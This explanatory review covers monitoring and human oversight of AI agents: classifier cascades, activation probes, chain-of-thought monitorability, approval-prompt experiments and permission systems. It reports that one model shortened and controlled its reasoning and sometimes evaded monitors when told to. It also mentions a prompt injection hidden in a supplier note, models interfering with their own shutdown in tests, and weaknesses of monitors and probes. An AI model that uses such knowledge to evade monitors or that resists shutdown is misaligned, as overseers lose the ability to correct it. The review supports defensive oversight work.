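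In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out that reviewing an alarm can require specialist knowledge. If a bank's agent turns down a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which may well take more than five minutes. They recommend monitoring high-stakes work heavily and routine work lightly. Suppose a tenth of the company's actions are high-stakes and include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. If the company monitors only those 100,000 actions, it gets about 109 alarms a day, of which nearly 8% are real, and reviewing them takes about nine hours. However, about 1.5 harmful actions a day go unnoticed instead of 0.5. The reduction in review time also depends on the company knowing in advance where the harm will occur.

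### Monitoring in stages

Another way to reduce the cost is to let a cheap monitor read everything and pass only suspicious cases to a more accurate one. Computer scientists have used such cascades since at least 2001, and the AI company Anthropic has published detailed figures for one. Its "constitutional classifiers" check conversations with its Claude models for prohibited content, mainly assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

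The first version was expensive. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the original:

| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% |
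| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation monitor first, classifier added for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides of a conversation helps because an answer may look harmless without the question. It also takes more compute, since a larger model has to read the answers. The cascade makes up for the extra compute. In the design that uses the least, an activation monitor scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything.

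Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computing required. That is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing, because the computing used by the classifier would not shrink in proportion.

The improvement in false alarms is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the first version, describes as not statistically significant. The fall is about a third when measured against the rebuilt original in the table, and two of the designs that use more compute flagged even less.

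The evidence on catching harmful requests is also thinner than the evidence on cost. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to get past the newest design, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts for the rebuilt original. At the rebuilt original's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average. If the attempts were independent, a design with that same rate would still have about a 12% chance of producing one or none.

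If the company's monitors worked at the rates in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, the first stage would send 55,000 of the million actions to the second, and the system would flag 500 for review. Reviewing them would take about 42 hours, half the original figure. If the first stage caught 98% of harmful actions and the second caught 95% of those it received, the system would catch 9.3 of the 10 harmful actions. About 490 of the 500 alarms would still be false.

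The saving in computing is much larger than the saving in labour, because the second monitor, which needs more computing, reads only one action in 18. In a plain cascade, the second stage cannot catch anything the first lets through. The designer therefore sets the first threshold low and accepts many unnecessary referrals, which use computing time but no human attention. The trial's rates come from chat conversations and a narrow class of prohibited content, so a company monitoring payments would need to measure its own rates.

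### Reading a model's activations

The cheap first stage in these systems is usually a probe, a small classifier that uses the monitored model's activations. At token j, the activations form a list of numbers xⱼ. Training on labelled examples gives the probe a list of weights w, and the simplest version averages the weighted activations over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model used as a classifier. A probe and a classifier also made less similar judgements than two classifiers did, which is why adding the probe improved detection as well as reducing computation.

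Averaging token scores can hide a harmful request in a long input. Suppose the request takes up 50 tokens that score +10 each, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead keeps the signal, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt could trigger a false alarm.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. They compared the probes with language models that read the same prompts under written instructions. Their chosen probe takes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. The results below compare it with the simplest probe and with Gemini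 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model.

| Test prompts | Simplest probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate short security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmful short prompts, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Harmful long prompts, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
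| Harmful conversations over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The simplest probe caught 86% of harmful short prompts but fewer than 1% of harmful long ones. The chosen probe largely fixed this weakness without being trained on long prompts. Including them would have made training 22 times as expensive. Another design, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

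False-positive rates vary just as much with the traffic. With the chosen probe, a million ordinary prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms, and a million legitimate security questions 67,000. A company whose customers defend computer networks could therefore have almost ten times the review work of a general chat service that uses the same probe.

Combining probes with language models gave a lower overall error than using either alone. In one arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model. Kramár and colleagues warn that the margins of error are wide. Their measure of overall error gives the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate, so a team more worried about missed attacks might choose a different probe.

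### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor can see what an agent did from its actions, and may be able to learn why from its chain of thought. OpenAI expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. Deliberately poor work is harder to detect, because a bad result on a difficult task looks the same whether the model tried and failed or held back. Similarly, when an invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, only its reasoning might reveal whether it misread the name or decided to ignore the supplier file.

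A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if it is readable and reasonably complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model does the scoring. The researchers first checked that it responded to deliberately damaged reasoning, then applied it to several leading models on difficult problems and found high scores. They recommend the method for tracking changes between models, alongside separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

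OpenAI's test suite, which Guan and colleagues published in 2025, measures more directly whether a monitor can work out what a model did. It has three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, they give the model a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the third, they ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. They give the monitor the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or both, and check its answers against a separate grader.

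The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. The score is suitable for comparing models, but it barely reflects how much review work a monitor creates. In the million-action example, the monitor would score 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.949. If its false-positive rate rose tenfold, the score would fall only to 0.941, while daily false alarms would rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

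Across this suite, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer. It is therefore troubling that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports lower monitorability for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can detect what the model is doing.

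Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra's chains of thought are longer, the gap with Sol largely closes in some tests but remains in others. In one of these, about health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent justification. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol even when it could see both reasoning and actions. It did better on Astra when it could see only actions, partly because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them, though OpenAI attributes some of that gain to flaws in the tests.

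Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it competition mathematics problems and allowed no chain of thought. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty equivalent to 30.9 minutes of human work, while Sol solved half at a difficulty equivalent to 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the result holds, Astra can do much harder work than Sol without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

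Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning in unrelated text, so tasks that still require long written reasoning remain easier to monitor.

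#### What might make reasoning less readable

Training could make an agent's reasoning less readable if developers use a monitor's verdict as a reward signal. Suppose a company penalises its invoice agent whenever a monitor finds suspicious reasoning. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer planning bad payments or by no longer writing the plans down. Both changes earn the same reward and reduce the number of flags. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats it as an open question which training pressures make reasoning less readable.

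OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, and is still investigating why the model's control over its reasoning increased. If OpenAI is right, keeping the monitor's verdict out of training is not enough to keep a model's reasoning readable.

Model design is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Their main worry was that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but this does not address the researchers' worry about future models.

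Less readable reasoning also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools and used a monitor to judge each model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but it may also have written down less of what the monitor looks for, and the flag counts alone cannot show how much each contributed. Tests that graded outcomes support the first explanation. In simulated office work without special instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

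### Whether test results hold in use

A company can estimate a monitor's false-positive rate fairly easily by running the monitor on real traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and counting the flags. When harm is very rare, nearly all flags are false, so the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate.

The catch rate is much harder to measure, because nobody knows which harmful actions the monitor has missed. In the million-action example, the monitor misses about one harmful action every two days. If staff checked 1,000 unflagged actions a day at random, they would find a missed one every five and a half years on average. Even if the catch rate were only 50%, they would need more than six months on average to find the first miss.

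Companies therefore have to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitor flags. If it catches 95 of 100, the true rate for actions of that kind probably lies between 89% and 98%. As with the test of two reviewers, the estimate holds only for cases like those tested. For example, a test with only short prompts would not have revealed that Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe missed nearly all the long ones. People who want to get past a monitor will also look for cases unlike those in its tests.

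The monitored model may behave differently in a test as well. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Grading errors also add uncertainty. In one test of whether agents obtain consent, most of the monitor's apparent misses on Astra were disagreements between the monitor and the grader over matters such as which file operation needed approval.

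Measurements also go out of date when the model changes. OpenAI trains its activation monitors separately for each model because activation patterns differ. A monitor that reads chains of thought can monitor a new model without retraining, but the move from Sol to Astra shows that its old catch rate may no longer apply.

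## Experiments with people who approve and interrupt agents

Permission checks and monitors often pass a doubtful case to a person. In the invoice example, that person is the finance manager, who can refuse a payment or halt the agent. In three experiments from 2026, people in a similar position let through about a quarter to three-fifths of the bad actions or faulty results they reviewed, depending on the task and what they could see.

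### Older research on automation

Researchers worried about how well people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reviews later studies which found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and understand less of what it is doing as it takes over more of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same irony to AI agents, arguing that the more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. Research on long watches, which began with radar operators in the 1940s, found that people detect fewer rare signals as the watch goes on.

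This research suggests three hypotheses about the finance manager. Someone who no longer handles invoices may forget what a bad one looks like, someone who has seen a thousand correct payments may stop checking, and someone who has been checking for hours may miss errors they would have caught that morning. Skills fade over months and attention fades over a shift, so experiments shorter than an hour mainly test whether people trust the agent too much.

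### A trial of rules written by users

A company can ask people to approve every action an AI agent takes, let a model decide which actions need approval, or let people write standing rules in advance. Yan (2026) compared these three designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* After exclusions, the study had 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in software. Each received $10 and supervised a simulated assistant through one day of e-mail, travel and errands.

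The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant proposed to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's bank transactions and permanently delete an old timesheet. The three groups differed in how they made decisions:

- With approval of each action, 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
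- With automated review, a model had assessed every action before the study. It let eight run and referred ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the 44 people in this group.
- With user-written rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five routine actions outside these categories ran automatically.

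| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People completed 94.1% of the required actions when they approved each one and 96.9% with automated review. Completion was also high with user-written rules. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

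The rules reduced the number of approval prompts, but the time they saved compared with approving each action was too small to distinguish from zero. Writing the rules took about 31 seconds on average, so they might save more time over several days. Contrary to another of Yan's predictions, the rules matched people's earlier preferences no better than automated review did.

#### Why the rules protected less

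Yan says the results challenge the expectation that standing rules give stronger control. Such rules are meant to let people decide once, in advance, and avoid a stream of prompts they might approve without thinking. But a rule settles a decision only if it says "allow" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones. They could not have known this when they wrote the rule.

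The many "ask" rules explain why this design did not do much better than approval of each action, but not why it did worse. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 had run automatically. Participants with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, while those asked to approve each action approved 40.3%. If the group with rules had also approved 40.3%, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly as much as the group asked to approve each action.

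Part of the difference in approval rates could come from selection, since people who chose "never" received no prompts to refuse. Selection cannot explain the lower overall protection, because that total also counts automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that any action that reached them was acceptable, but the trial did not test this. Some people also changed their minds, approving 24 of 56 overreach actions for which participants had answered "never" in a questionnaire before the task.

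Yan later added some participants to the group with rules, without random assignment. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the difference between this group and the group that approved each action was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them were in the group with rules.

More importantly, many users might welcome some of the actions counted as "overreach", such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group allowed. Without the airport call, people approved 32% of overreach prompts when asked to approve each action and 61% when they had written rules, so the difference remains. However, the money and messages were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own.

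In automated review, the model referred every overreach action to a person, but people still approved 46.1% of them. A monitor that only prompts a person is therefore limited by how well that person judges the action.

### What an approval prompt contains

A better approval prompt can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

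The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt. The simplest version contained a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

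| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

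Hossain and colleagues also tested the program that traced where each file came from. It blocked any action that it judged to be a violation or could not assess. In 120 malicious runs with each of two small agents, this reduced the number of harmful actions carried out from 52 to six for one agent and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The program had complete, trustworthy records, which a company may lack. A company that has such records has little reason to ask a person to enforce a rule as explicit as "summary totals only". Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the program cannot decide, with a note of the missing evidence.

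### Approval fatigue and rare events

Approval fatigue means approving requests with less and less thought because there are so many of them. The idea comes partly from research on computer security. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if they resembled familiar ones. Some users of agents stop using approval prompts altogether. Of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved actions that the user's settings approved automatically.

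The 2026 experiments provide little evidence about how quickly approval fatigue sets in. In Yan's trial, the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, the opposite of what fatigue would predict. But sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment answered 12 requests in about 20 minutes. Both conditions are very different from using a tool that asks for approval hundreds of times in a working session.

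Malicious requests were also unrealistically common. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and its reviewers perform as the volunteers did. With short descriptions, they would approve five or six unsafe requests, refuse about 80 legitimate ones and spend 4.5 hours on the work. With prompts arranged by consequence, they would approve two or three unsafe requests, refuse about 140 legitimate ones and spend 9.2 hours. For each additional unsafe request they stopped, they would refuse about 19 more legitimate ones and work about an hour and a half longer.

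Those rates would probably change in deployment. Reviewers who see one unsafe request in a hundred are likely to approve more readily than volunteers who see one in two. They would then refuse fewer legitimate requests and miss more of the unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues call for experiments that vary how often violations occur, which would measure this effect.

### Confidence and missed errors

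People have more time when they review finished work than when they answer a prompt, but they still miss many errors. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passed the automatic checks. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34.

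In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the code would not return the expected balance of zero. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. Their checks addressed a relevant risk in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed by other routes.

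A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people. It does fit the older finding that people relax when automation works.

An interface can increase people's misplaced trust in an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in ordinary lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason is that the new display put prominent green check marks beside requirements, including some that had not been met.

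Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people found that many could be deceived through an agent. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy. But warnings alone may not be enough. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning.

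### Several agents at once

Even one agent can exhaust a supervisor's attention, and supervising several divides it. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents, compared with about five for an adult reader. Even at the lower rate, three agents would produce text about 19 times as fast as their supervisor could read it.

Long and colleagues tested a tool that helps developers plan work for several agents, keeps a log for each and shows which ones need attention. Sixteen developers worked with and without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3. It did not significantly improve their sense of control or their reported success in redirecting agents. Running more agents is only useful for oversight if developers can also judge the agents' work.

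*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded errors while one person ran X-ray experiments with several AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors in three experiments. Other agents caught many of the rest, often by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. The study observed one team and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many errors the person would have caught while supervising fewer agents.

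### Stopping an agent in mid-task

An approval prompt makes the agent wait, but a supervisor who needs to interrupt an agent has to notice a problem, understand it and reach the control while the agent is still acting and the situation is changing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operated a computer screen. The display showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

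Suppose an invoice agent makes a payment every five seconds. With the best version of Hossain and colleagues' prompt, the median decision took about 33 seconds. If the finance manager takes that long to assess a suspicious payment, six more go out before the manager can stop the agent. Showing the manager more information might improve the decision but let more payments through.

Slowing the agent at the right points may therefore help more than a prominent stop button. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing users the plan beforehand, asking for confirmation before irreversible steps and preferring drafts or dry runs. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown in which to cancel reversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a finding that users would rather confirm intermediate steps than only the final result, because an early error can spread and force them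 to start again.

People who see a problem cannot always correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, so a test of an off switch should check that the system has stopped.

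### What to measure

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions does not show how carefully they review them. A log of 1,000 approved payments looks the same whether the manager studied every invoice or none. If 10 of the payments were bad, a manager who approved all 1,000 without reading the invoices would be right 99% of the time but would prevent no harm.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect), and found that these can differ widely. Yan's participants also reported high control in all three groups, with no reliable difference between groups, even though the group with rules blocked less.

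#### Detection

A test of detection needs both bad and legitimate requests, because someone could catch every bad payment by refusing them all. Let H be the share of bad requests that a person refuses and F the share of legitimate requests that they wrongly refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such choices, separates two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

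The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The quantity d′ is zero when someone refuses good and bad requests equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The quantity c measures their general tendency to approve or refuse, and is positive when they lean towards approval.

In Hossain and colleagues' pooled results, d′ rises from about 1.26 with short descriptions to 1.77 with the same requests arranged by consequence, which means people became better at recognising unsafe requests. The value of c falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, which means they also became more willing to refuse in general. A frightening warning might only make people more willing to refuse, and a company that counted only the bad requests it stopped would see that as progress.

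The right balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends on how harmful each is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models that audited other models' work. Giving the auditors a detailed record of how a model had reached its answer reduced the share of flawed items they missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct items they wrongly rejected from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of flawed and correct items, the detailed record was worthwhile only if a miss was more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Researchers can make the same calculation for human reviewers.

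#### Intervention, mental load and recovery

Intervention requires more than detecting a problem. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants recognised a defect through relevant checks in 30 cases, but did not fix it in four of them. A company should record whether a reviewer stopped the right action and left legitimate work alone. It should measure response time from the start of the harmful behaviour to its end. Counting the agent's actions during that time is also useful, since a one-minute delay matters more with a fast agent.

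Mental load affects how long people can keep performing well. Researchers often measure it with NASA-TLX, a six-item questionnaire, as Hossain and colleagues did in their experiment. The prompts that led to the best decisions there were also much more demanding than the short descriptions, so a company should test them both early and late in a shift. Body sensors are not yet a reliable substitute for the questionnaire, since heart and breathing measurements in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did not distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it.

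Recovery covers what remains wrong after the agent stops, how much of it people can undo and how long that takes. A company could test all of this by planting bad payments in a copy of its accounts, as it would to test a monitor. It would then record whether the manager noticed, how many more payments went out and whether the accounts balanced afterwards.

### From volunteers to trained staff

Trained staff have several advantages over volunteers. An accounts clerk knows the company's suppliers, can telephone one of them and may lose their job over a careless approval. Skill also helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of silent defects and beginners fixed 16.7%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that skill at the task matters more than familiarity with the tool, but the experiment included only seven advanced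 programmers and six beginners.

Practice with feedback may help too. The programmers fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their results. They didn't check more often, but they were better at choosing what to check and interpreting the evidence. Some of the gain could have come from getting used to the tasks or suspecting a trap. Staff who rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong would not get the same benefit.

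Short trials also leave out some of the problems of professional work. Staff may approve requests for hours, see a violation once a month and be under pressure to keep payments moving. The miss rates from these experiments should not be used as estimates for a finance department, because they could be too high or too low. The comparisons between designs are more useful. Accountants, like volunteers, probably need to see where an attachment came from before they can judge it. It is less clear whether they would keep reading a detailed prompt after the thousandth harmless request. Finding out would require a trial that lasts weeks, with violations as rare as they are in real work.

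## How agents are supervised in practice

Researchers running an experiment decide which requests people see and what information comes with them, but in ordinary use people decide for themselves which tools an agent gets, how often it has to ask for approval and whether to read its requests. Download counts, product tests, surveys and developers' records each provide partial evidence of these choices.

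### Which tools people give to agents

To support their case for monitoring, Srikumar and Nguyen write that the share of "action" tools, which let an agent edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein (2026) calculated these figures in *How are AI agents used?* by counting downloads, not by observing agents at work.

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 19,388 public MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools, for a total of 177,436 tools. A language model sorted these into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with its choice 81% of the time. Across the 3,854 servers for which Stein had monthly download figures, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%.

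The method counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a server for controlling a web browser has seven tools that click or type and three that read pages. If developers install it 1,000 times, the method counts 7,000 uses of action tools and 3,000 of reading tools, even if the agents only ever read pages. The data also leave out servers that run remotely, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect tools developers are trying out. The figure is good evidence that developers increasingly install software that lets agents act, but not that 65% of agents' tool calls change anything.

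Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools such as browser control. Permissions for these tools are harder to set because an agent allowed to use a browser can download malicious software as well as an invoice, whereas a tool that only transfers money has more predictable risks. The number of payment tools has grown about as fast as the number of public tools overall. Stein found 1,578 public servers that could make payments in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025. That is a 34-fold increase, compared with about 36-fold for public tools of all kinds.

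### How products ask for permission

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research designs with five commercial agents. It looks at permissions that individual users can set, because one traveller may want an agent to send passport details to a specialist travel agency while another may never want to share them. A permission system has to let the user state such a rule, translate it into a form that software can apply, and detect actions that break it.

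Twelve of the research designs reduce the work of stating rules, mostly by accepting rules written in ordinary language or by predicting them from the task. Eleven express the rules in a formal notation. Twelve detect violations with ordinary program code or by asking the user, so they don't depend on a language model's judgement. No design does all three, and none comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. A finance manager might therefore be able to write "pay only suppliers we have used before" in plain English, but would have to trust a model to interpret it.

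Michael and Roesner tested each product with a new account in May and June 2026. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, then asked them to do simple tasks under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and tried the tasks again.

| Agent | Who decided on an action | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | The user, or an AI reviewer without notice | Switch off the AI reviewer and keep the tool |
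| Claude Cowork (desktop) | The user | Withdraw a session's folder access within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The agent | Set any permissions for its remote browser |
| Codex (desktop) | The user, or an AI reviewer if switched on | Apply the AI reviewer to some tools only |

The Claude chatbot produced the most surprising result. It lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but it created an e-mail draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. A log entry in the browser marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect a prompt every time.

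Products are more likely than research designs to let users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 research designs clearly allow this, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Most of the products have some such option, though it does not always work as users might expect. For example, Claude Cowork does not carry permissions over into a new session, but an old session's permissions still apply when a user reopens it.

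Michael and Roesner conclude that the products tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or control. They tested a few simple tasks on agents from two companies and could not inspect the code. They saw Claude skip a prompt but could not tell how often this happens to other users.

### What programmers report doing

*Let the Agent Do It?* examines how people use these settings. Researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. The 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions could choose several answers, and they described supervising agents before, during and after the work.

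| Stage | Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Set limits through configuration or standing instructions | 50.5% |
| During | Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| During | Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| During | Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |
| After | Check the finished result | 52.3% |
| Any | Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

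Nearly 62% of participants would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Almost everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. Participants also considered whether they could undo an action, so deleting a backed-up file worried them less than changing a system setting. Permission prompts seldom help people judge this, and the researchers suggest that prompts should state whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it.

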